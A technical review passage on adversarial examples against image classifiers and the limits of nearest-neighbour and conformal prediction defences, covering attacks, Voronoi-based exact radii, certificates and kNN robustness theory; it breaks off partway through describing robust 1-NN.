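# Limits of nearest-neighbour and conformal defences against adversarial examples

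## Background: adversarial examples, neighbour votes and conformal prediction

Nearest-neighbour and conformal defences aim to protect machine-learning classifiers against adversarial examples. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, for instance by matching a scanned image to a digit from 0 to 9. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, to make the classifier mislabel it. Nearest-neighbour defences label an input, or refuse it, according to the training examples it most resembles. Conformal defences compare an input's score with scores on held-out data, and return either a measure of support for a label or a set of possible labels. Both are based on statistical methods that are older than the study of adversarial examples.

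### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) set out the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits that work with the first attack on deep image classifiers. Take an image x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f, and a wrong label l. The attacker looks for the change r that solves:

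minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is impractical to find for most neural networks (models built from layers of simple units with adjustable weights), so the 2013 work replaced the label condition with a penalty. It minimised c‖r‖ plus a loss, a number that is low when the network assigns l, and tried different values of c until the network assigned the wrong label l to an image close to x.

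Most tests of defences fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an input x, and check whether the classifier mislabels any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

The bars ‖·‖ stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The same change can have very different sizes in the two norms, so a budget means little unless its norm is given. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784. Switching one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.0 in both norms. Lightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of only 0.1 in l-infinity, but 0.1 ×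 √784 = 2.8 in l2.

The size of a perturbation budget also means little unless the data is specified. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked MNIST images with an l-infinity budget of 0.25, which they thought fair because each pixel is practically either ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits easily. On a photograph, they changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image network, with a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Norms are used to approximate whether two images look the same to a person, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

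Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter using a weighted sum, the basic operation of a network. Suppose a unit adds up n pixels with weights of average size m. If each pixel shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.1, m = 0.05 and 784 pixels, the sum rises by 3.92. The effect grows with the number of pixels even though the l-infinity size of the change stays at 0.1.

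### Standard attacks and adversarial training

The usual attacks follow a gradient. For each pixel, the gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel changes. Four attacks recur throughout the literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the loss on the true label: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient).
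- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that move in smaller steps and clips the total change to ε.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated steps, usually from a random starting point within the budget, and returns the image to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the budget.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the wrong label wins.

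The test suite of *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) consists of these four attacks and a fifth, DeepFool. The paper notes that FGSM is designed for speed and succeeds relatively rarely at small perturbation budgets. FGSM can be very effective when the budget is large. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on MNIST with ε = 0.25 and raised the error rate of a maxout network (a type of neural network) to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

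Adversarial training, the usual baseline for robustness, trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them, which they regenerated as the network changed. This reduced error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. The 17.9% error rate was measured only against FGSM, which takes a single step, and a stronger attack may find errors that FGSM misses.

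Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right at every point within the perturbation budget. An attack tries only some of those points, so testing with attacks gives only an upper estimate. Defensive distillation is the standard example of how misleading that estimate can be. This defence trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one, and it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks that found adversarial examples for every image they tried, which showed that the 0.5% reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

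### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model, data and defence in full. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) assume that this attacker knows the type of classifier, the training data and all parameters, but cannot interfere with training. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence around it. A black-box attacker can access only the model's outputs, or builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the real one.

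Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, examples made on the ordinary network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, and examples made on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error on the ordinary one. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than it seems to, which is one reason Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption realistic as well as conservative.

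An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Knowing how the defence works makes such an attack possible, but a tester may know everything about a neighbour-based defence and still run ordinary PGD on the underlying network, ignoring the neighbours. This test is nominally white-box, but its result provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

### The k-nearest-neighbour rule

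The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) rule needs no training beyond storing labelled examples. Given a new input, it measures the distance to every stored example, takes the k closest, and returns their most common label. With k = 5 and neighbours labelled 3, 3, 8, 3 and 5, the answer is 3.

On raw pixels, the distance is usually the l2 distance between the two images' pixel values. This helps the defence because, by the triangle inequality, an attacker with an l2 budget of ε can change the distance from the input to any training example by at most ε. However, pixel distance is a crude measure of visual similarity. For example, a handwritten 7 moved a few pixels to the left may be farther from the original 7 than from some 9.

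For this reason many systems look for neighbours among the internal features of a neural network. Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, and later layers tend to bring images of the same class together. The designer passes every training example through the network once and stores the output of a chosen layer. The system then passes a new input through the same layers and takes a vote among the labels of the training examples whose stored outputs are nearest. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) does this at every layer and combines the votes with conformal prediction.

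Comparing features gives better neighbours, but the pixel budget no longer directly limits the distance between them. Papernot and McDaniel themselves attribute adversarial examples to small perturbations that grow from one layer to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier criticised treating distance between network features as perceptual distance, since two images that look identical to a person can have features that belong to different classes. A neighbour vote on features may therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbations that fool the network.

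### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the raw output of a model into a set of labels with a stated probability of containing the right one. Its original form retrains the model for every candidate label, which is too slow for a neural network. The split version, also called inductive, trains once and keeps some labelled data aside. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as the most widely used form. It works as follows:

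1. Train a model, and choose a nonconformity score s(x, y) that says how badly input x and label y fit earlier data. Higher means a worse fit. A common choice is 1 minus the network's softmax output for y, that is, its estimated probability for that label. Another is the number of nearest neighbours whose label differs from y.
2. Take a calibration set of n labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute the score of each with its true label.
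3. For a new input x and each candidate label y, compute the p-value: count the calibration scores that are at least as high as s(x, y), add 1, and divide by n + 1.
4. Choose an error rate α and keep every label whose p-value is greater than α. These labels form the prediction set.

A threshold on the scores gives the same prediction set. The threshold is the calibration score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from low to high. The set contains every label whose score does not exceed this threshold.

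Suppose a digit classifier has nine calibration scores: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.27, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.85. For a new image, the network's softmax outputs are 0.70 for a 3, 0.24 for an 8, 0.05 for a 5 and 0.01 in total for the other seven digits.

| Candidate label | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 3 | (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 1 | (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2 |
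| 5 | 0.95 | 0 | (0 + 1)/10 = 0.1 |
| Any other digit | at least 0.99 | 0 | (0 + 1)/10 = 0.1 |

At α = 0.2 the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62, and the prediction set contains only the 3. At α = 0.1 the threshold is the ninth score, 0.85, and the set also contains the 8. At α = 0.05 the rule calls for a tenth score, but there are only nine. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the convention in this case is to set the threshold to infinity, so the set contains all ten digits. With nine scores, no digit can be excluded at the 95% level, because no p-value can fall below 1/10.

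### The coverage theorem and its premise

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. The theorem states that if the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, then

P(true label is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − α.

If no two scores tie, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not overly conservative.

The n + 1 examples are exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are calibration and test examples drawn without replacement from a shuffled pool, even though those draws are not independent.

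The proof is short when all scores differ. Because the order of the examples carries no information, the test example's score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks when placed among the n calibration scores. It is among the k lowest with probability k/(n + 1), and the threshold rule picks k so that this fraction is at least 1 − α. The added 1 in the p-value counts the test example itself. Without it, an ordinary input could receive a p-value of 0. The argument does not depend on the quality of the model, so coverage holds even for a bad model, though the prediction sets are then large and uninformative.

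The probability in the theorem is an average over draws of the calibration set and over test inputs, so coverage can vary considerably between calibration sets and between inputs. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives bounds on the error rate that a single calibration set may produce. (Its scores run the other way, with higher values for a better fit.) For example, with nine continuous scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the highest score. The true coverage falls below 80% whenever all nine scores lie in the lowest 80% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 13%. Vovk's simpler bound implies that, with 500 calibration examples, the error rate is within about 5 percentage points of α for at least 90% of calibration sets.

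The averaging over test inputs is harder to fix. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a stated error rate of 5% that errs on 10% of men and no women. He proves that, without further assumptions, no method can offer a useful guarantee for each input separately. If no single input has positive probability, such a guarantee requires prediction sets with an expected size of at least (1 − α) times the number of labels, which is nine out of ten digits when α = 0.1. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists weaker guarantees that remain possible, such as coverage within groups of inputs or within each label. The lack of a per-input guarantee is a serious problem for a defence, because an attacker chooses which inputs to alter and has no reason to spread the errors evenly.

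### Why the two families looked promising

A neighbour vote is appealing as a defence partly because its output changes in steps. A small change to an input usually leaves its k nearest neighbours the same, so the output does not change. When one neighbour replaces another, the output may jump. The gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so FGSM, BIM and PGD have no direction to follow, and the Carlini-Wagner attack has no smooth function to minimise. Attacks through a substitute model did not seem to help either. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks built on other types of classifier failed against nearest neighbours, and they found the same in their own. These obstacles make adversarial examples harder to find, but they do not make them fewer or move them farther from the original image.

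Each vote in a neighbour vote also comes from a training example that a person can look at. Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that an attacker would have to bring the input close to training examples of the wrong class at every layer, and that this would be hard to do without changing what the image shows.

Unlike most defences, conformal prediction came with a theorem, which holds for any model and any score, and for a finite number of examples. It also suggested a way to flag unusual inputs, because an input for which every label has a low p-value is unlike anything in the calibration data. How well this works depends on the score. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%. A softmax output of 0.976 means a score of 0.024, so the wrong label would receive a p-value of 0.9 against the nine calibration scores above. A score that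 counts neighbours does not rely on the network's stated confidence, which was a good reason to combine the two families. However, the theorem requires exchangeable data, and an attacker who alters the test inputs breaks that condition, as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*.

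## The robustness radius: how far an input must move to change its nearest neighbours

A neighbour vote gives a gradient attack no direction to follow, but an adversarial example may still lie very close to the original input. The robustness radius measures how close. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, define it for a classifier f and an input x as the size of the smallest change that alters the label:

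ρ(f, x) = min ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The definition uses the label the classifier gives to x, even if that label is wrong, so a misclassified input has a radius too. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose radius exceeds ε.

An attack that succeeds with a change of size 2 proves that the radius is at most 2. A certificate proves that no change below a given size can alter the label, so the radius is at least that size. The smallest successful attack on a neural network is usually much larger than the largest certified size, but for a classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour (1-NN), the two can be equal.

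### Voronoi cells

Each training example has a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other. 1-NN gives every point in a cell the label of that cell's example. The label therefore changes only when an input crosses into a cell of another class, so the robustness radius is the distance from the input to the nearest such cell.

The border between two cells lies on the bisector of their examples, the set of points equally far from both. In Euclidean distance, the bisector is flat and perpendicular to the line joining the two examples. Each cell consists of the points on its own example's side of all n − 1 bisectors, so it is a convex polyhedron. With other distances, the bisectors may not be flat and the cells may not be convex. The distance here is the one the classifier uses to find neighbours, and the attacker's budget can be in any norm.

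The shape of the cells is one reason to expect 1-NN to be robust. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class's data as a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. When training examples cover the surface densely, their cells are long in the directions away from it. An attacker can then move an input a long way at a right angle to the surface without leaving its cell.

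Computing all the cells is infeasible for images. The computation needed for a full Voronoi diagram of n examples in d dimensions can grow as n to the power d/2, and d/2 is 392 for an MNIST image. Most of that computation goes into finding the corners and edges where bisectors meet, and finding the distance to one cell does not require a list of them.

### Two lower bounds on the radius

Take a training example a with the same label as x, and an example b with a different label. Write |·| for Euclidean length, and suppose the attacker adds a change δ to x. The altered input is at least as close to b as to a when

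|x + δ − b|² ≤ |x + δ − a|².

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling |δ|² turns this into

δ · (b − a) ≥ (|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / 2.

For a given length of δ, the product on the left is largest when δ points in the direction from a to b, and it then equals |δ| × |b − a|. If x starts out closer to a, the shortest change that reaches the bisector therefore has length

(|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / (2|b − a|).

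To make a training example b from another class the nearest neighbour, the attacker must move the input to the bisector between b and every training example of the input's own class. The distance to the farthest of these bisectors is a lower bound on how far the input must move, and the smallest such bound over all b is a lower bound on the robustness radius. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) use this last bound as a quick certificate for 1-NN in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*.

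A cruder bound needs only two distances. Let A be the distance from x to the nearest same-class example and B the distance to the nearest example of any other class. By the triangle inequality, a change of length |δ| leaves some same-class example within A + |δ| and every other-class example at least B − |δ| away. The label stays the same as long as A + |δ| < B − |δ|, so the radius is at least

(B − A) / 2.

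The bisector bound is never worse than the triangle bound. Its numerator factors into (|x − b| − |x − a|) × (|x − b| + |x − a|), and the second factor is at least |b − a|, again by the triangle inequality. The distance to the bisector is therefore at least (|x − b| − |x − a|)/2, which is the triangle bound. The two bounds are equal if x lies on the line segment between a and b, which is rare in high dimensions. But the triangle bound holds in any norm, provided that the classifier and the budget both use that norm.

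### A worked example in the plane

An input x lies at (0, 0). Its class has training examples at (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the other class has one at (2, 0). The nearest same-class example is at distance 1, and the other-class example is at distance 2.

| Calculation | Result | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle bound, (2 − 1)/2 | 0.50 | radius is at least this |
| Bisector of (0, 1) and (2, 0), (4 − 1)/(2√5) | 0.67 | radius is at least this |
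| Bisector of (1, −1) and (2, 0), (4 − 2)/(2√2) | 0.71 | radius is at least this |
| Nearest point beyond both bisectors | 0.85 | exact radius |
| Straight line from x towards (2, 0) | 1.00 | radius is at most this |

The exact radius is the length of the shortest change δ = (u, v) that satisfies both 2u − v ≥ 1.5, which is needed to reach the first bisector, and u + v ≥ 1, which is needed to reach the second. The shortest change that reaches the first bisector is (0.6, −0.3), but it fails the second condition. The shortest change that reaches the second is (0.5, 0.5), but it fails the first. The shortest change that meets both conditions ends where the bisectors cross, at δ = (5/6, 1/6), so the radius is 0.85. All three training examples are 1.18 away from that point.

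The last row of the table shows how a simple attack can overestimate the smallest adversarial change. An input that moves straight towards (2, 0) stays closer to (1, −1) until it reaches (1, 0), so this attack needs a change of 1.00. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work had assumed the smallest adversarial change lies on such a line. They show that the true minimum can lie off that line, and that the straight-line answer can be too large by any factor.

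### The exact attack: one programme per cell

The attack of Yang and colleagues goes through every cell with a different label, finds the point in that cell closest to x, and keeps the closest point overall. Each search minimises a distance subject to linear constraints, one for each bisector. This is a quadratic programme for an l2 budget, a standard problem with fast solvers, and a linear programme for an l-infinity budget. With n training examples there are at most n − 1 searches, each with at most n − 1 constraints.

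Yang and colleagues prove that the result is an optimal adversarial example, so the distance found also certifies that no smaller change would alter the prediction. They note that *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) introduced the same optimal attack for 1-NN at about the same time. Such efficiency is unusual. Finding the smallest adversarial change is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU units and for large collections of decision trees, so no fast general method is known for them.

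Yang and colleagues compared their exact attack with three earlier ones on nine two-class datasets, using 100 correctly classified inputs from each and measuring changes in l-infinity. One earlier attack moved the input towards a group of other-class examples, another queried the classifier as a black box, and the third followed the gradient of a smooth substitute. The exact attack needed the smallest average change on all nine datasets. The best earlier attack needed about 1.2 times as much on two artificial datasets with two features each, and 2.8 times as much on two classes of clothing images from Fashion-MNIST (0.080 against 0.029). On the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, the best earlier attack needed 0.161 and the exact attack 0.070.

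With errors this large, anyone who judges a defence by the earlier attacks may think a classifier is more than twice as robust as it is. The figures for images do not translate into pixel budgets, because the experiment first compressed each image to 25 numbers. Yang and colleagues also used the exact attack to test adversarial pruning, a defence that removes training examples too close to another class.

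A faster version searches only the cells of the 50 nearest other-class examples. For 1-NN, the average radius it found was never more than about 4% above the exact value.

### Attacks and certificates from the same programme

Wang, Liu and colleagues also solve one quadratic programme for each other-class example b, but require the altered input to be closer to b only than to the same-class examples. If another example of a wrong class is closer still, the label is wrong anyway. For each same-class example a, let c_a = (|x − b|² − |x − a|²)/2. The primal problem is:

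minimise ½|δ|² subject to δ · (b − a) ≥ c_a for every same-class a.

Any δ that meets the constraints is a successful attack, even if it is not the shortest, so its length is an upper bound on the radius.

The dual problem gives certificates. It assigns a multiplier λ_a ≥ 0 to each constraint and adds up the vectors λ_a(b − a) to get a single vector w. Its value is

D = Σ λ_a c_a − ½|w|².

For any δ that meets the constraints, Σ λ_a c_a ≤ δ · w ≤ ½|δ|² + ½|w|². Hence D ≤ ½|δ|² for any choice of multipliers. If D is positive, no change shorter than √(2D) can make the input closer to b than to all same-class examples.

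In the example above, c is 1.5 for (0, 1) and 1 for (1, −1). Multipliers of 0.2 and 0.4 give w = (0.8, 0.2) and D = 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.34 = 0.36, which certifies a radius of 0.8485, slightly below the exact value of 0.8498. The best multipliers give the exact value, because the primal minimum equals the dual maximum. If only one multiplier is above zero, the best result is the earlier bisector bound.

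An attacker can stop after solving the problem for one b. A certificate has to cover every b, since a single cheap one is enough to change the label. On MNIST that means about 54,000 problems per test image, and a commercial solver took 20 seconds for one problem with 6,000 training examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues reduced the work in two ways:

- They start with the b nearest to x and keep the shortest attack found so far. If even one bisector between b and a same-class example is farther away than that attack, b cannot improve on it and they skip its problem. On average only 2.53 problems per image remained.
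- They solve the dual by raising or lowering one multiplier at a time, always the one that promises the largest gain. This is fast because most multipliers end at zero. In a sample of 100 problems, about 50 out of 7,613 were above zero on average.

They then measured the l2 radius of 1-NN on 100 correctly classified test images from each of two datasets:

| Method | Type of result | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
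|---|---|---|---|
| Bisector bound | certificate | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| All necessary programmes | exact | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Programmes for the 10 nearest other-class examples | attack | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Programme for the nearest one only | attack | 1.530 | 1.142 |
| Gradient attack on a smooth substitute | attack | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Straight line, best of 10 tries | attack | 1.755 | 1.413 |
| Straight line towards a class mean | attack | 4.561 | 4.179 |

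The exact calculation took 178 seconds for the 100 MNIST images, about as long as the gradient attack, which took 164. The bisector bound was 92% of the exact value on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST, and it didn't require solving any optimisation problems. An attack towards the class mean would have given a radius three or four times too large.

An average radius of 1.491 is small. Switching two MNIST pixels from black to white moves an image by 1.41 in l2, although the optimal attack usually spreads its change over many pixels. The programmes do not require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, so the radius may be somewhat larger for an attacker who must produce a valid image.

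Wang, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of test images that 1-NN either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify within an l-infinity budget of 0.1. It was 27.06% on MNIST, compared with an ordinary test error of 3.41%, and 78.25% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 23.47%. These figures are exact, which is rare for robust accuracy, so no better attack can lower 1-NN's robust accuracy of 72.94% on MNIST at this budget. The budget is modest, though, at less than half the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues considered fair for MNIST.

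Under attack with the same budget, a small convolutional network had an error of 81.68% on MNIST and 81.85% on Fashion-MNIST. The advantage of 1-NN is clear on MNIST and slight on Fashion-MNIST. The paper mentions no adversarial training for this network, so the comparison does not show how 1-NN would fare against an adversarially trained network, the usual baseline. The network's certified error was 100% on both datasets, partly because certificates for networks are loose. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they expect its ordinary accuracy to be poor on harder datasets of colour photographs, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

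### Why more than one neighbour is hard

With k = 3, the label depends on which three training examples are nearest. Each set of three has its own cell, the points that have exactly those three as their nearest neighbours. The cells are still convex polyhedra, and the exact attack still works in principle, but the number of cells makes it difficult. Yang and colleagues give that number as up to "n choose k", the number of ways to pick k examples out of n. Each cell has k(n − k) constraints, because every member of the set must be closer than every example outside it.

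The 60,000 MNIST training images produce 60,000 cells when k = 1, up to about 3.6 × 10¹³ when k = 3, and up to about 6.5 × 10²¹ when k = 5. The number of constraints per cell grows much more slowly, from 59,999 to 179,991 and 299,975. Some cells are empty. For instance, if three examples lie on a line, no point has the two outer ones as its two nearest neighbours. However, we do not know in advance which cells an algorithm can ignore.

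The approximate attack of Yang and colleagues searches only 50 cells, and on 3-NN it beat the earlier attacks on all nine datasets. On the digits 1 and 7, it needed a change of 0.097, while the best earlier attack needed 0.221. There are no exact values for comparison, so these results are only upper bounds on the radius.

Certificates are easier to extend to larger k. With two classes and k = 3, an attacker must bring two other-class examples into the nearest three, with at most one same-class example closer than they are. For each other-class example b, Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore take the distance to the second-farthest bisector instead of the farthest, and then take the second-smallest of these distances over all b instead of the smallest. For any odd k, the same rule applies with position (k + 1)/2, and the calculation takes no longer as k grows. With more than two classes, treating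 all wrong labels as one class still gives a valid lower bound.

On the MNIST digits 0 and 8, this certificate and the best attack gave the following average l2 changes:

| k | Certificate | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues call these bounds tight, but that description fits k = 1 much better than k = 9. The attack's result is 10% above the certificate when k = 1 and 73% above it when k = 9. As k grows, the attack's result rises, which suggests a more robust classifier, but the certificate falls slightly. The true radius could follow either trend. The attack's result may rise only because the search gets worse as the number of cells grows rapidly.

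*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) tries to avoid checking most cells by searching outwards from the input. A higher-order Voronoi diagram divides space into cells, each made up of the points that share the same k nearest examples. The algorithm, GeoAdEx, starts in the cell containing x and keeps a queue of the faces that lead to neighbouring cells, sorted by distance from x. It crosses the nearest face first, adds the new cell's faces to the queue, and continues until it enters a cell with a different label. Because it reaches faces in order of distance, the first such cell gives the closest adversarial example. If the search stops early, the distance to the last face taken from the queue is a certified lower bound on the robustness radius.

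Crossing a face replaces one member of the current set of k neighbours. A theorem in the paper limits the candidates to points whose ordinary cells touch the ordinary cell of at least one current member. Listing all the touching cells still takes a lot of computation, so in practice GeoAdEx considers only a limited number of candidates. It can therefore miss the nearest wrong-class cell, in which case neither guarantee holds.

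With this shortcut, GeoAdEx found adversarial examples up to 25% closer than earlier attacks did for k = 3, 5 and 7, which confirms that those attacks had overestimated the radius, but it usually took longer to run. On Diabetes, a dataset of 568 training points with eight features each, 14 of 100 searches still reached the 100-second time limit, and for these the method returned the result of its starting gradient attack. The largest dataset in the experiments had 15,000 training points, and none had more than 54 features. The method is still far from being able to compute an exact radius for k above 1 on full-size images.

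### Certificates for neighbours among learned features

When the neighbour vote uses a network's features, the calculations above give a radius in feature space, not in pixel space. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, extend the 1-NN certificate to pixel space by limiting how much the network can stretch distances.

A feature map g is L-Lipschitz if |g(x₁) − g(x₂)| ≤ L|x₁ − x₂| for every pair of inputs. A pixel change of length ε then moves the features by at most Lε. If no feature change shorter than r can alter the label, no pixel change shorter than r/L can alter it either. With the triangle bound, the certified pixel radius is

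(B − A) / (2L),

where A and B are now distances between features. For example, if the nearest same-class features are 3 away, the nearest other-class features are 5 away and L = 2, the certificate is 0.5. Rescaling the features does not help, because halving every feature halves both B − A and L. The result is only a lower bound, even if the radius in feature space is exact. The nearest wrong-class point in feature space may not correspond to any image, and the network may stretch distances near x by much less than L.

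This certificate is almost useless for an ordinary network. Sitawarin and Wagner measured the most that their basic network stretched distances near each of 1,000 MNIST test images, and the average was 26. L must be at least that large, so the certificate would be at most 1/26 of the radius in feature space. For the certified defence, they instead trained the encoder half of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them), with L restricted to 1. They also trained it to push the features of different classes apart.

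On MNIST, 1-NN on the first layer of this encoder classified 97.01% of clean test images correctly. The average certified l2 radius was 0.86. The certificate covered a change of 0.5 for 80% of test images, a change of 1 for 36%, and a change of 1.5 for 7%. A gradient attack on the same classifier needed an average change of 1.82, so the true average radius lies between 0.86 and 1.82. Sitawarin and Wagner attribute the gap both to the looseness of the triangle bound and to the attack's failure to find the smallest change.

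Running 1-NN on raw pixels gave an average certificate of 0.96, higher than on any layer of the encoder, and an accuracy of 96.83%. Using the deepest layer instead raised accuracy to 97.52% but reduced the average certificate to 0.39, and only 27% of test images remained certified at 0.5. A limit of L = 1 prevents the network from stretching distances but still allows it to shrink them. Each layer slightly shrank the distances between classes, which reduced the certificate.

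Much of the looseness comes from the triangle bound. On raw MNIST pixels it gave an average radius of 0.96, while Wang, Liu and colleagues found an exact average of 1.491 and a bisector bound of 1.370. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test images, but it suggests that the bisector bound, which also works on Lipschitz features, could have certified considerably larger changes for the same classifier.

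## When nearest neighbours can be robust: sample size, dimension and class separation

An exact robustness radius describes one classifier built on one training set, so it does not show whether more data would help. Wang and colleagues analysed the radius of a kNN classifier as the number of training examples, n, grows without limit, and found that its behaviour depends on k and on how certain the labels are.

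The analysis covers two classes, 0 and 1, under l2 distance, and η(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1. For a clearly written digit, η(x) is 0 or 1. For a shellfish described by seven measurements and labelled by whether it is older than 10.5 years, η(x) may be 0.7, because animals with the same measurements differ in age. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts 1 whenever η(x) is at least ½. It has the lowest possible ordinary error, but its robustness radius may be small.

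### With a fixed k, the radius can shrink to zero

The first theorem of Wang and colleagues applies when the inputs have a probability density, η is continuous near x, and η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. For any fixed k, the robustness radius at x then converges in probability to 0 as n grows.

The proof places many small, non-overlapping balls within distance t of x. With enough data, every ball contains at least k training examples, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it. In each ball, these k neighbours all have label 1 with positive probability, and all have label 0 with positive probability. With enough balls, both cases almost certainly occur somewhere. The classifier then gives different labels to two points within t of x, so one of those labels must differ from the label of x.

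Suppose the correct label is 1 throughout a region, but 5% of labels there are 0 by mistake. With k = 1, every mislabelled training example creates a small pocket of wrong answers, and more data brings these pockets closer to any input. With k = 5, most of the neighbours are mislabelled in about one neighbourhood in 860, so the pockets are rarer, but they still appear as the data grow. Ordinary accuracy hardly reveals the problem, because 1-NN disagrees with the label of a new input 9.5% of the time, against 5% for the Bayes-optimal classifier.

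The premise about uncertain labels is essential, because Wang and colleagues also prove that kNN becomes both accurate and robust in the interior of a region where the labels are certain (η is exactly 0 or 1).

### How large k must be when labels are uncertain

To make kNN accurate, it is enough that k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Robustness needs more, because an attacker can look for the one point near x where the vote goes wrong. The second result of Wang and colleagues therefore uses a k so large that, with high probability, the average label in every ball containing k examples is close to its expected value. This happens when k is of order

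√(d n log n),

where d is the number of features. The classifier then agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier at every point the attacker can reach, except where η is close to ½. As n grows, its robustness approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, so kNN is robust only where the Bayes-optimal classifier is.

The full condition multiplies this expression by a constant and divides it by the required gap between η and ½. The values below leave out both factors. The first three rows are the datasets Wang and colleagues used in their experiments.

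| Dataset | Features | Training examples | √(d n log n) | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon (two artificial crescents) | 2 | 2,000 | 174 | 9% |
| Abalone (the shellfish) | 7 | 500 | 147 | 29% |
| MNIST digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 2,000 | 3,452 | 173% |
| All of MNIST | 784 | 60,000 | 22,749 | 38% |

For the digits 1 and 7, the formula requires more neighbours than there are training images. On all of MNIST it requires about 22,700, but each class has only about 6,000 examples, so at least 16,700 of the neighbours would come from the wrong classes. With 784 features, the training set would need about 4.8 million images for k to fall to 5% of its size.

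Wang and colleagues call such a k too high to use in practice. Their condition is sufficient, but they leave open whether it is necessary and what happens for k between the two regimes. So kNN with 50 neighbours has no robustness guarantee on MNIST, but the theorem doesn't show that it must be fragile.

### Robust 1-NN

A different remedy keeps k = 1 and removes the training examples that create pockets. The robust 1-NN of Wang and colleagues does this in three steps:

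1. For each training example, take the average label of its nearest neighbours in the training set. If the average is clearly above or below ½, the example gets a confident label. Otherwise it gets none.
2. Mark every example whose own label matches its confident label, provided that all training examples within a distance r have the same confident label.
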